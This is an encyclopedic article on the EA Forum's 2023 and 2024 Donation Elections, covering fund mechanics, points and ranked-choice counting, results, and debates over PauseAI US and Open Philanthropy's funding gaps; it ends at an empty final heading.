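# The EA Forum Donation Elections of 2023 and 2024

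## How the Donation Election Fund worked

In the EA Forum Donation Elections, users of an online discussion site voted to decide how to split a pot of donated money among charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the site, held the first election in late 2023 and the second in late 2024. The Donation Election Fund, as the pot was called, totalled $34,856 in 2023 and about $25,600 in 2024. Three winners split the fund each year. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works across several fields of charity, and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities, won a share in both years.

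Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences for the movement, supports its local groups and maintains the EA Forum, where members publish research, appeal for money and debate which charities deserve it. The Forum has a few thousand active users in a typical month. Users spent 292,526 hours there in the year to June 2023, according to the *Trustees' Report* (2023) of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA at the time.

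### Cause areas, and why donors disagree about them

EA donors sort charities into broad fields called cause areas. *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* (Lizka, 2023) used four. (Lizka is the username of the CEA employee who organised the first election.) Global health and wellbeing included groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Animal welfare included The Humane League, which presses companies to go cage-free. Catastrophic risks and the far future included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, and ALLFED, which studies how to keep people fed after a disaster disables electricity or industry. The fourth group included organisations that serve several fields or the movement itself, such as Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

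People who share the aim of doing the most good still disagree about which of these fields to fund, partly for moral reasons. Choosing between bed nets and hen welfare requires some view of how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a human's, which no trial measures. Lizka's *Winners in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* quotes one voter who had "struggled for years to come up with a ratio I can defend" and had settled for giving 80 percent to whichever human or animal charity currently looked best. Another voter wanted to lift most people out of poverty first and then turn to animals.

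Donors also disagree about how much to trust estimates they cannot check. Researchers can measure within a few years how bed nets affect malaria. Work on AI risk may accomplish nothing, or may help prevent an enormous disaster. One voter thought work on AI risk clearly had the highest expected value, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. Another considered projects against global catastrophes uncertain, hard to evaluate and not short of money.

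That last complaint, about money, does not depend on ethics. Even the most important field can have little use for another $100 if it lacks skilled people rather than money. A number of voters worked in one field, often reducing threats to humanity's survival, and wanted their donations to go to another, some for this reason.

A donor could accept the charities' own cost estimates and still not know which charity to fund. In 2023 MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, put the cost of mentoring one more scholar at $21,000, according to Lizka. A year later the Shrimp Welfare Project, answering on the Forum thread *How would your project use extra funding* (2024), said that a $55,000 machine would stun at least 120 million shrimps a year before slaughter, or more than 2,000 shrimps per dollar per year. At that rate, $21,000 would pay for stunning over 40 million shrimps a year.

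### From donation to payout

The election was the main event of each Giving Season, the Forum's yearly run of donation-themed activities in November and December. Each election began with the fund, to which anyone could contribute, including people who could not vote. Small rewards encouraged contributions. Toby Tremlett, also of CEA, managed the 2024 election, and Tremlett's *Donation Election Fund Announcement* (2024) offered anyone who gave more than $50 a deliberately bad drawing of an animal of their choice.

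In 2023 CEA used fundraisers on the platform of Giving What We Can, so only charities on Giving What We Can's list could take part. This excluded some that asked to join, such as Doebem, a Brazilian charity evaluator. In 2024 the American arm of Effective Ventures held the fund and collected donations through every.org, a charitable giving website. This opened the election to many more charities, but British donors could no longer claim Gift Aid, the tax relief that adds 25 pence to each pound given. Effective Ventures' *EA Forum Donation Election Fund 2024* (2024) committed the organisation to following the vote, but allowed it to change or stop the election in case of fraud or technical failure and then distribute the money at its own discretion.

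Marginal Funding Week followed in mid-November, when organisations explained what they would do with extra donations. EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week* defines a funding gap as the difference between an organisation's current resources and what it needs to achieve its goals. The next dollar often buys something different from the average dollar. For example, grants already covered the Shrimp Welfare Project's salaries and its work in India until the end of 2026, so new money would go to its slaughter programme. A reader objected that cost-effectiveness figures ought to include overheads. The charity replied that the estimate on its website did include them, that its appeal for extra money used the more favourable marginal figure, and that the truth lay somewhere between the two. Voters comparing several dozen such appeals had to check for themselves what each figure included.

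In 2023, 19 organisations wrote full posts for the week and 23 left shorter comments. In 2024, 46 wrote posts and 25 left comments. The increase was probably due largely to a new rule in the *Giving Season 2024 Announcement* (2024) that only charities that posted or commented during the week could be candidates.

CEA then settled the list of candidates. In 2023 it started with some likely favourites, and users could add others from Giving What We Can's list by filling in a form and raising at least $50 for the candidate. In 2024 a candidate had to be a registered charity in the United States or the United Kingdom, or a project with such a charity as its legal sponsor. All candidates competed in a single contest, so a voter who cared about several fields had to compare, for example, malaria nets with AI research. *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2024)* (Tremlett, 2024)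 grouped the candidates by cause area only to make the list easier to read.

Voting ran from 1 to 15 December in 2023 and from 18 November to 3 December in 2024. Only people who had opened Forum accounts before about 22 October of that year could vote, and each person could vote only once, even if they had several accounts. The cut-off fell at about the time CEA announced each Giving Season, so a charity's supporters had little chance to hear of the election and open accounts to swing it. The organisers acknowledged in Lizka's *EA Forum: plans for Giving Season 2023* that the rule also excluded genuine newcomers. Voters did not have to donate, and donating did not increase their voting power.

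Only the top three candidates received money from the fund, which they shared in proportion to their final votes.

### The $5,000 match

In both years, CEA promised to match the first $5,000 that users put into the fund. The 2023 offer covered at most $1,000 from any one person.

Tremlett warned donors that a $20 gift would probably not add $40 to the fund, because CEA's $5,000 match would run out quickly. If other people's donations were enough to use up the match, CEA would pay the same amount whether or not a particular donor gave, so that donor's $20 would add only $20. The 2023 totals support this, since users gave $29,856 of the $34,856. That was about six times what the match required, so nearly any one of them could have given nothing without changing CEA's contribution.

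In 2023, the match did move $5,000 from CEA to the winners, though few individual donors could take credit for it. The money came from a Forum budget for prizes, and anything left unspent at the end of the year would probably have gone into CEA's general funds. Tremlett suggested reading the offer as a sign that the team took the election seriously, and possibly as a chance to move CEA's money towards projects that users had chosen. CEA added a second match near the end of the 2024 election.

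### Why pool the money, and who should not

Every candidate could already receive donations in other ways, but the organisers hoped a shared fund would encourage discussion above all. Tremlett wrote that many members had joined the movement in the previous couple of years and had probably missed earlier debates about how to choose a charity, while longer-standing members might not have examined their views for some time. The organisers hoped a larger fund would give readers a reason to follow the arguments and charities a reason to explain their plans in detail. They also expected donors to the fund to feel more invested in the outcome.

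The organisers also wanted to learn what Forum users prioritise, and they expected a vote over real money to show this better than a vote over a trivial sum. This is plausible, though the stakes for each voter were still modest, since the 341 people who voted in 2023 each directed about $100 on average.

Another argument was that voters might choose better than the donor would alone, or might correct for biases that the donor would disown on reflection. Tremlett did not rely on this argument, and noted that anyone with that aim could give to a fund run by grantmakers instead. Effective Ventures went a little further and suggested that winning the vote was a sign that a charity would use the money well. That is true only if Forum users are good judges of charities, which nobody had yet tested.

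The organisers were fairly open about who should not give to the fund. Tremlett advised people not to donate if they had good reason to think a specific charity would do more good with the money, for instance because they had privileged knowledge about it. People whose favourite charities could not legally be candidates also had less reason to give. Effective Ventures advised against donating for people who both expected the winners to be less promising than their usual choice and saw little value in boosting participation, and for anyone who should not be donating at all that year.

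Voting didn't require a donation, so a donor with a firm favourite could give directly to that charity and still vote for it. Giving to the fund instead earned them no extra say and let the voters collectively decide where the money went. The fund made most sense for people who valued the event itself or had no strong view about where their money should go.

### Counting ranked ballots

Voters distributed points among the candidates in 2023 and ranked them in 2024. CEA counted the 2024 rankings using a version of instant-runoff voting, which Tremlett's *Donation Election: How to vote* (2024) describes. Each ballot first counted for its top-ranked candidate. The candidate with the fewest ballots then dropped out, and each of those ballots passed to the next remaining candidate on the voter's list. This step was repeated until three candidates remained, and the money was divided in proportion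 to their totals at that point. Political elections that use instant-runoff voting instead stop counting once one candidate holds more than half of the votes.

Voters did not have to rank every candidate. If every candidate on a ballot was eliminated, the ballot was "exhausted" and had no further effect on the result.

In a hypothetical example, eleven voters divide $1,100 among four charities called Nets, Hens, Labs and Seeds. Nets, Hens and Labs each get three first-choice votes, and Seeds gets two. Seeds has the fewest, so it drops out. One of its supporters ranked Nets second, so that ballot moves to Nets. The other ranked only Seeds, so that ballot is exhausted. Ten ballots remain, and each is now worth $110.

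| Charity | First choices | After Seeds drops out | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 3 | 4 | $440 |
| Hens | 3 | 3 | $330 |
| Labs | 3 | 3 | $330 |
| Seeds | 2 | – | $0 |

If the second Seeds supporter had listed Hens as a backup, all eleven ballots would have counted at the end, with four for Nets, four for Hens and three for Labs. The payouts would have been $400, $400 and $300. Because that supporter left the rest of the ballot blank, Hens received $70 less, of which $40 went to Nets and $30 to Labs.

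## The 2023 election: a points ballot, and fourth place for the Long-Term Future Fund

Twenty-four charities and funds stood in the first election. Users could add candidates to CEA's starting list until 21 November if they raised $50 for each one. Lizka (2023), in *Participate in the Donation Election and the first weekly theme*, wrote that this requirement was meant to keep out candidates that few people wanted. An earlier outline, *EA Forum plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023), had suggested $100 and possibly a cap of about 20 candidates.

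Lizka listed six of the 24 under catastrophic risks and the far future. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants mainly on risks from advanced AI and pandemics. MIRI wanted money for technical research and public outreach, and ALLFED for more research and for turning its findings into policy. The list also included the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, and two funds from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. These were the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations as a reserve for humanity to use in future emergencies.

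Voters had no direct way to fund the training of AI safety researchers. MATS and PIBBSS, a programme that studies parallels between natural and artificial systems, had both published funding gaps, but neither was a candidate. PIBBSS put the cost of one more research affiliate at $35,000 for six months. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on catastrophic-risk policy in Spanish-speaking countries, submitted the form but was still waiting for its fundraising page in the last hours before the deadline. Lizka conceded that the announcements had been confusing and offered to list some of the excluded charities elsewhere on the site. One voter who backed MIRI wished that other projects had been on the ballot and hoped MIRI would pass some of the money on to them.

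### How the points ballot worked

Voters could give any number of points to any number of candidates. The organisers asked them to spread the points as they would divide the fund itself, so a voter who thought one charity should get three times as much as another would give it three times as many points. CEA then counted the ballots as follows:

1. It scaled every ballot to the same total, so that 600, 200 and 200 points counted for no more than 6, 2 and 2.
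2. It added up each candidate's points and removed the candidate with the fewest.
3. It rescaled the ballots that had supported that candidate, so that their remaining choices kept the same ratios and again added up to a full ballot.
4. It repeated the second and third steps until three candidates were left, and divided the fund in proportion to their totals.

Suppose a voter gives A 6 points, B 2 and C 2, and that A and then B drop out:

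| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot as cast | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| After A drops out | – | 5 | 5 |
| After B drops out | – | – | 10 |

If C dropped out too, the ballot would be exhausted. CEA treated exhausted ballots as if the voter had spread the points equally over all the remaining candidates. Under the ranked ballot that replaced this method in 2024, exhausted ballots were no longer counted. The organisers reasoned that if many people had backed only unpopular charities, many voters would not have thought much about the eventual winners or would have rated them lower, so a more even split would make sense. The rule could not change who won, because an exhausted ballot added the same amount to every remaining candidate. It only affected how evenly the winners shared the money.

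### Why points, and what critics wanted instead

According to *EA Forum plans for Giving Season 2023*, the organisers first expected to use approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they support. They switched to points to measure the strength of people's preferences. A ranking shows that a voter prefers A to B, but not whether they would give A twice as much money or a hundred times as much. The organisers also thought that deciding on a ratio was a better exercise for voters than ranking charities. Lizka objected that approval voting would give people with unusual tastes little reason to tick a favourite that was bound to lose.

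Some users suggested quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same candidate takes more credits than the last. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. This encourages people to put a little towards shared goods that they might otherwise leave others to fund. Lizka saw little need for that here, since voters were judging where a common pot would do the most good. Lizka also worried about collusion. Two friends with 100 credits each could each give ten votes to a different charity, but if they agreed to split their credits evenly between the two charities, each charity would get about 14 votes.

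The main objection to the points ballot was that giving points to one charity could hurt another that the voter preferred. One commenter argued that voters should therefore put all their points on a single candidate. Another disagreed, saying that if a voter split points between A and B, the whole ballot would pass to B if A dropped out. The first commenter then gave an example in which four candidates remain and one must be eliminated. Before the last voter's 100 points are added, A has 933 points, B has 977, C has 1,000 and D has 1,001. The voter likes both A and B, but prefers A.

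| Voter's split | A | B | C | D | Drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to A, 40 to B | 993 | 1,017 | 1,000 | 1,001 | A |
| 70 to A, 30 to B | 1,003 | 1,007 | 1,000 | 1,001 | C |
| 90 to A, 10 to B | 1,023 | 987 | 1,000 | 1,001 | B |

With a 60–40 split, the voter's points for B push it past A, and A, the voter's favourite, is eliminated. A 70–30 split saves both. Nobody could know this in advance, and an honest ballot can easily eliminate the voter's favourite.

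The commenter thought that approval voting, ordinary instant-runoff voting and methods based on pairwise comparison would all avoid the problem. Instant-runoff voting does, because a second choice counts only after the first has dropped out. Approval voting doesn't entirely, because a voter who ticks both A and B can't help A beat B for the last place. The commenter proposed that CEA first pick the three winners, by approval or from the order of candidates on each ballot, and only then use the points to divide the money. This seems like a good suggestion, because it would have kept strength of preference for the payout, where that information was most useful. Even so, the commenter thought the example improbable and the flaw not critical.

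Another critic asked why the organisers had invented a method when voting theorists had already studied so many.

A voter could get around the problem by giving nearly all their points to a first choice, nearly all of the rest to a second, and so on, making the ballot close to a ranking. At least one voter did this and argued that it was the best strategy. Lizka agreed that, under reasonable assumptions, it was, but found that few people had used it. Most voters seem to have taken the instructions literally. The median voter gave their first choice only twice as many points as their second, and just seven people who voted for more than one candidate gave their first choice at least 20 times as many points as their second.

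### The result

The 341 voters chose Rethink Priorities, the EA Animal Welfare Fund (AWF) and the Incubated Charities Fund of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) came fourth and received no money. The table shows the winners and the six risk-reduction candidates.

| Candidate | Share of initial points | Share of voters giving it points | Outcome |
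|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 13% | 41% | $12,847.75 |
| Incubated Charities Fund | 9% | 37% | $11,351.11 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 9% | 33% | $10,657.07 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 10% | 28% | Out in round 21 |
| ALLFED | 4% | 17% | Out in round 13 |
| MIRI | 3% | 11% | Out in round 10 |
| Founders Pledge, Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | 2% | 13% | Out in round 9 |
| NTI biosecurity programme | 2% | 11% | Out in round 5 |
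| Founders Pledge, Patient Philanthropy Fund | 1% | 8% | Out in round 2 |

Risk reduction as a whole received 22 percent of the initial points but none of the money. Global health received 18 percent and also had no winner, although some people voted for the Incubated Charities Fund to support new global health charities. Animal welfare and the cross-cause group received 30 percent each. The cross-cause group, which included Rethink Priorities and the Incubated Charities Fund, received more than two-thirds of the money.

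About 27 percent of voters had given no points to any of the three winners, so CEA divided their ballots equally among them. By a rough calculation, excluding those ballots would have given Rethink Priorities about $450 more, mostly from AWF's share.

### Why LTFF lost from second place

LTFF was second on initial points, ahead of AWF and the Incubated Charities Fund by only about one percent of all points, or roughly three or four people's entire ballots. The four leading candidates together held only about 41 percent of the points. The other 59 percent belonged to candidates that dropped out, so the outcome depended heavily on where those points went.

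Most of those 59 percentage points were unlikely to go to LTFF. About 21 came from other animal charities and 18 from global health charities, compared with 12 from the other risk-reduction candidates. (The published table lists Fish Welfare Initiative twice and omits Wild Animal Initiative. One of the two rows is presumably Wild Animal Initiative's, which doesn't affect the total for animal charities.) Apart from the equal shares of exhausted ballots, a candidate could gain points only from voters who had initially given it some. LTFF was on 28 percent of ballots, and the three winners were on 33 to 41 percent.

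LTFF was more likely than any other candidate to get its supporters' top score. This helped it in the first round, when each voter's points were spread across all their choices, but mattered less later, when points from eliminated charities went to whichever finalists the voter had also listed.

A commenter used CEA's spreadsheet to trace these transfers. No candidate's points appeared to go mostly to others in the same cause area, so LTFF did not receive most of the points from ALLFED or MIRI. Its clearest gain came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build the movement. When that fund was eliminated, more than twice as many of its points went to LTFF as to Rethink Priorities, the next largest recipient. When LTFF was eliminated in the final round, Rethink Priorities received almost as many of its points as the other two winners combined.

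LTFF probably finished behind AWF mainly because fewer voters wanted to fund risk reduction at all. About 47 percent gave points to at least one of the six risk-reduction candidates, while 62 percent supported some animal charity. The figures give only limited support to vote-splitting among the six as an explanation. About two in five of the voters who supported at least one of them left LTFF off their ballots, and LTFF might have overtaken AWF if more of them had included it as a backup. But AWF did no better in its own field, since nearly half of the voters who supported an animal charity left it out.

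MIRI started fourteenth, with about 38 supporters, and was never in contention. Half of those supporters gave it 90 percent of its points. One of them said they chose MIRI because they trusted Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its best-known researchers, to pick good grantmakers.

### Would another method have changed the winners?

Lizka tried several rough recounts after the election. Approval voting produces the same three winners if any points at all count as approval, and much the same result if approval requires at least 10 percent of a voter's points. At 20 percent, LTFF returns to the top three, as one would expect for a charity with fewer but keener supporters.

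Lizka also converted the points into rankings, ignoring any candidate with less than 5 percent of a voter's points and breaking ties at random. The same three won, with LTFF fourth and GiveWell's All Grants Fund fifth. The Incubated Charities Fund and AWF were so close that their order sometimes changed between runs. Lizka warned against relying too heavily on these results, because other ways of converting points into ranks could give different answers. The voter who had used points to imitate a ranking also objected that the recounts misrepresented such ballots, since a voter might approve of a charity despite giving it a tiny score.

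The rule that only three candidates could win probably mattered more than the choice of ballot. If CEA had averaged everyone's points and paid all the candidates accordingly, as one user proposed, risk reduction would have received about $7,700, including about $3,500 for LTFF and about $1,000 for MIRI. If it had kept three winners but chosen them by initial points, LTFF would have taken the Incubated Charities Fund's place and received almost $11,000.

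Lizka was inclined to drop the three-winner rule in any future election, so that people who disagreed with the majority could still get some money to their choices. The drawback was the cost of sending very small sums to the least popular charities. CEA noticed how awkward the rule made the count only after announcing it, when people had already donated on those terms.

### What moved the voters

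Seventy-four voters left a note about their choices. Many mentioned Rethink Priorities' fundraising appeal, and some singled out its annual survey of the movement or its research on how to weigh the welfare of different species. Supporters of the Incubated Charities Fund tended to praise its teams and track record. One liked that Charity Entrepreneurship was "actually doing something" instead of analysis, and another leaned towards far-future causes but thought some organisations' salaries were too high.

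Several people said they had moved towards animal welfare because of a single post, which argued that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, should give animals most of the money it spent on present-day problems. The post has 537 karma, the Forum's score for upvotes, the highest of any listed in EA Forum's *Donation Election (2023)*. Rethink Priorities' appeal has 211. LTFF had also argued its case, but two of its main posts appeared in August, well before the voting, and a November post about grants it had narrowly rejected drew less attention, with 95 karma. The EA Forum index contains no post by MIRI.

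Some voters tried to correct for how they thought others would vote. One expected strong support for far-future causes and so voted for poverty and animal charities. A voter who worked on AI risk chose animal charities partly to show that animal welfare belonged at the centre of the movement. Another favoured far-future organisations but gave some points to animal charities in case all the finalists were animal charities. Votes like this last one helped AWF, which could gain support late in the count from people who had preferred something else.

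One ALLFED supporter thought it was the only existential-risk charity for which small donations mattered much, because the others lacked talent more than money. LTFF had been saying since August that it was unusually short of funds, so this voter had either missed that or not believed it.

CEA also asked whether the season's activities had changed people's donation priorities. About 32 percent of voters said yes, although 94 of those 110 people had changed only "a bit". Another 54 percent reported no change, and the rest left the question blank. Voters whose priorities had changed tended to give more to the three winners, as well as to ALLFED and The Humane League, and less to GiveDirectly, the EA Infrastructure Fund and MIRI. This is fairly weak evidence that the discussion helped the winners, because the group was small, the answers were self-reported, and people who change their minds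 may have had different tastes to begin with.

### Turnout

The 341 voters were about 8 percent of the 4,443 people who used the Forum that November. Lizka had at one point given even odds of reaching 400 voters. Some people felt unqualified to vote, and Lizka guessed that others had not heard about the election, had no favourite on the list or had not got round to voting. Many monthly users visit only about once a week, which probably made them less likely to take part.

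The result therefore mostly reflects the views of the Forum's heavier users. A reader asked how the result would change if votes were weighted by karma, and how long the voters had been on the site. Lizka agreed to see what could be checked safely but was wary of identifying individual voters.

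## The 2024 election: a ranked ballot with running totals, and the campaign for PauseAI US

The second election had 485 voters, up from 341, and 39 candidates, up from 24. Candidates now had to take part in Marginal Funding Week and have American or British charitable status. A commenter on the *Giving Season 2024 Announcement* called the two-country rule "damaging and completely arbitrary". CEA explained that paying charities elsewhere took much more work, and that the staff who would have done it also had other projects to support.

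Voters now ranked candidates instead of giving them points, and could change their rankings as often as they liked. Once 100 people had voted, a banner on the Forum's front page showed the three leading candidates and their totals. The organisers hoped users would react to the emerging result, and opened a thread where voters could explain and debate their choices.

### Tactics, blocs and ties

Public totals make tactical voting much easier, and readers could expand the banner to see who was just outside the top three. Suppose a voter's favourite was safely in the top three and their second choice was fourth. Moving the second choice to the top of their ballot might lift it into the top three, and their favourite would still win money, though slightly less. The rules in *Donation Election* explicitly allowed this. When a user asked why, the answer in the comments was that nobody could detect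 tactical voting, because nobody else knows a voter's real preferences.

CEA had ways to catch people voting from several accounts, and threatened to ban them. It also reserved the right to cancel votes if large groups voted for their own organisations, or if someone mobilised a bloc by means other than rational persuasion. A few dozen loyal staff and volunteers could plausibly have changed the winners of an election this small, whereas a tactical voter had only one vote. Individuals could still vote for their employers. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, ranked it first and wrote that this felt "a bit icky".

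One frequent commenter, Jason, still worried that some causes were better than others at getting their supporters to vote, and wanted to see separate results for voters with a lot of karma. Sarah Cheng, who helped run the election, pointed out that voters needed accounts created before the announcement.

The organisers also feared that people would wait until the last minute to vote, when nobody could respond, so they announced only that voting would end sometime on 3 December. A commenter pointed out that staff who knew the hour could exploit it. The organisers promised that they would agree on the hour beforehand and that none of them would vote after the evening of 2 December.

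The organisers took longer to decide how to handle ties. They first considered keeping voting open until a tie for third place broke, but choosing the closing time based on the votes might have introduced bias. They then preferred to split the fund four ways, or to toss a coin if they couldn't. A commenter pointed out that ties were more likely in the early rounds, among the weakest candidates, and that these could matter too, since eliminating one tied candidate might transfer enough votes to the other to lift it out of last place. The organisers eventually built random tie-breaking into the count.

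Because of a technical fault, the voting portal could at first handle only 30 candidates, so a random group was missing from each early voter's ballot. Tremlett (2024), in *Donation Election Discussion Thread*, announced a fix the next day and suggested that people vote again. One early voter would have put The Midas Project around fifth but had not been able to rank it.

### What the AI safety charities wanted

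Of the 39 candidates that Tremlett listed, 16 were animal charities, nine worked on global health and six on AI safety. Three more worked on pandemics or other catastrophes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which came fourth in 2023, was not on the list. Voters who wanted grantmakers to choose animal projects for them could pick the EA Animal Welfare Fund (AWF), but the list had no equivalent fund for AI safety.

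| Charity | What it does | What it wanted money for |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Trains AI safety researchers | More scholars in summer 2025, at $35,000 each |
| Apart Research | Researches AI safety | $7,000–25,000 for a new website and sharing internal resources, $20,000 for conferences, $15,000–30,000 for research, including on how to test AI models |
| PIBBSS | Studies parallels between natural and artificial systems | Researchers' salaries, and summer fellows at about $20,000 each |
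| Whylome | Does scientific research in Vermont | Consultants and assistants to speed up model building, and running costs |
| The Midas Project | Campaigns for AI companies to act responsibly | $119,000 to last until mid-2025, mainly for a programme director and a campaigner |
| PauseAI US | Protests and lobbies for a global pause on frontier AI development | $260,000 a year for three salaries, plus up to $15,000 for events and $24,000 for running costs |

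Tremlett had used ChatGPT to summarise the charities' appeals and told readers to treat the summaries with caution. The MATS figure for the cost of one more scholar, at least, matches the appeal by Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director. It was well above the $21,000 that MATS had quoted a year earlier, and the entire election fund would not have covered it.

MATS had access to much larger donors. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies Open Philanthropy's money, gave it $660,000 in December 2024 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation (Good Ventures, *MATS Research*, 2024). That grant was more than 25 times the size of the election fund.

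### The case for PauseAI US

PauseAI US wanted an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI systems. Holly Elmore, its director, expected most of the benefit to come from making milder safety measures look reasonable. One member of its small staff had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August. The group had money only until the end of 2024 and needed about $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025.

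While voting was open and her group was close to the top three, Elmore posted an appeal for votes. She asked the moderators to delete it if it broke the rules, but the rules encouraged posts arguing for a charity. She named AWF as the main rival and said she had often given to it herself. She argued that small donations helped a small organisation more. Individual gifts of about $400 to $10,000, together with a grant, had let her leave her job and organise protests full-time. She then had to create a legal entity, find a sponsor and do all the fundraising. AWF, she wrote, was already established and would not "go back to being one person or stop existing" if it lost.

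Elmore added that the group had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy would not fund it "for political reasons". The group had received some preliminary grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, but nothing in that fund's main round.

Elmore was right that the money would matter more to PauseAI US than to AWF, which had distributed $3.7 million that year. But a third-place prize of about $8,000 would have covered only around ten days of PauseAI US's planned spending. Elmore's argument also depends on the group's work being worth expanding, which critics disputed elsewhere on the Forum.

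Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) made a fuller case. Dickens compared 28 organisations, mostly in AI policy, ranked PauseAI US second and planned to give it $30,000, more than all three election winners would receive together. He thought lobbying policymakers would probably do more good than public protest if both had similar funding, but that an extra dollar might go further on protest, which had almost no funding, partly because institutional funders disliked it. He preferred PauseAI US to its international counterpart because most of the leading AI companies are American. He had limited confidence in his choice, later describing himself as picking "whichever bad plan seems the least bad", and he distrusted much of the research on whether protests work.

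Dickens also took Open Philanthropy's support as a mild reason not to fund an AI policy group, because he thought Open Philanthropy avoided groups that opposed AI companies or prioritized extinction risk. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called this bizarre, but after some discussion accepted it as reasonable given Dickens's premises. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had just recommended a grant to Palisade Research, which was fourth on Dickens's list.

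### Critics who thought it did harm

Mikhail Samin wrote that PauseAI US was probably doing more harm than good. He was raising money for the only organisation that Dickens had ranked above it. His main example was a protest in February 2024 against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". Samin said that OpenAI was only helping the Pentagon's research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing suicide prevention among veterans, and that some protesters felt deceived when they learned this. Dickens agreed that the message was misleading but did not think Elmore had intended to deceive anyone, and he kept his ranking. One misleading protest is a fair reason to trust a group less, but it doesn't show that the group's work is harmful overall.

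Eevee's thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* (2024), which opened during the voting, collected broader objections. Marcus Abramovitch thought that a pause was very unlikely and that other regulation, such as mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities, would slow AI development and have other benefits. Greg Colbourn replied that such tests achieve little unless developers have to stop when a model fails them.

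Abramovitch also called the protests juvenile and recalled protesters describing the heads of AI companies as evil. A reader checked the video Abramovitch had linked and did not find this. The chants called the executives "reckless", which another commenter thought fairly tame. Abramovitch admitted the error but still held that protests like this make AI safety look unserious to people who know little about it.

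Matrice Jacobine argued that PauseAI was copying the climate movement without a similar scientific consensus behind it, and that alliances with artists or copyright holders could lead it to support policies that have little to do with extinction. Colbourn thought the evidence on AI was comparable to the evidence on climate change in the late 1980s.

Matthew Barnett objected that a pause would delay the cures and economic growth that advanced AI could bring. He would not accept a five-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but might campaign for one that lowered it by 10 points, a reduction he considered implausible. Jacobine, though also a critic of PauseAI, replied that someone who gives full weight to future generations should accept much longer delays for small reductions in risk. Much of the disagreement depended on how much a pause would reduce the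 risk, which nobody in the thread had a good way to measure.

After the election, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a different worry on Dickens's post. Protests, he wrote, might use up AI companies' goodwill towards safety advocates. That goodwill could matter a great deal if the companies one day have to decide how much of their computing power to devote to safety. Alexander was undecided about activism overall, and most optimistic about preparing for a later campaign, when the danger would be more obvious.

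### A group with keen supporters and opponents

PauseAI US won no money, but it had more first-choice votes than two of the three winners. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 43 people ranked it first, compared with 36 for the Shrimp Welfare Project and 32 for Rethink Priorities. But it appeared on only 166 ballots, while each winner appeared on about 250. Like the Long-Term Future Fund the year before, it had many committed supporters, but too few other voters ranked it as a backup.

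Some voters strongly opposed PauseAI US. Of the 44 people who ranked every candidate, ten put it last, twice as many as for any other charity. The commenter who counted them warned that much of the pattern in last places was probably noise, though if last places had been spread randomly, each candidate would have received about one. People who ranked all 39 charities are also unlikely to be typical voters. A last place could not hurt PauseAI US directly, because instant-runoff voting treats a candidate ranked last on a full ballot much like one the voter left off.

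The appeals won some people over. Cheng was sceptical of pausing AI but found Elmore's funding appeal "surprisingly convincing" and made PauseAI US her top choice, partly because it would struggle to raise money elsewhere. Another supporter had no firm view on a pause but wanted more public pressure to slow AI down.

A year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025), Elmore recalled spending "tons of time" on demanding questions without winning the election money. Separate donations from some readers of the discussion made the effort financially worthwhile, but Elmore was unsure whether the time would have been better spent elsewhere.

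### Voting for what Open Philanthropy had dropped

Like PauseAI US, AWF asked voters to make up for Open Philanthropy's choices. Good Ventures had recently withdrawn from work on shrimp, farmed insects and wild animals, which left established charities short of money. AWF estimated that it could use $1.75 million to help fill the gaps.

Many voters on Tremlett's thread gave this as a reason for their rankings. Abraham Rowe put Wild Animal Initiative first, followed by the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on insects and similar animals. Rowe had founded Wild Animal Initiative and disclosed ties to Arthropoda. Open Philanthropy had once funded the first two heavily but could now fund none of the three. Another voter moved the Shrimp Welfare Project up from a low rank after reading in the thread that few other donors would support it.

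Jackson Wagner applied the same logic to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), the leading global health candidate, suggesting that a donation to such a well-known charity might replace money that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given. Wagner preferred newer charities and those that Open Philanthropy avoided for political reasons, including PauseAI.

Arthropoda needed new donations more than the Shrimp Welfare Project did. The shrimp charity already had grants for its overheads, while some of Arthropoda's projects might not happen without new donations. Ariel Simnegar ranked Arthropoda higher for this reason. But when Arthropoda dropped out of the running count in late November, it had 31 votes to the shrimp charity's 46. About half of Arthropoda's votes then passed to the Shrimp Welfare Project. Tremlett guessed that name recognition explained much of the difference.

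The withdrawals also make the result harder to read as a statement of priorities. Aaron Bergman hoped the vote would show Open Philanthropy that the movement disagreed with it giving most of its marginal dollars to global health. Another user objected that "people are literally voting based on what OP is not funding". A voter who thinks malaria and shrimp deserve equal funding might rank shrimp first only because malaria charities already have more. Jason countered that the two leaders at the time, Rethink Priorities and AWF, did not work only in areas that Open Philanthropy avoided. That is true, but both spent some of their flexible money on those areas.

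### The last round

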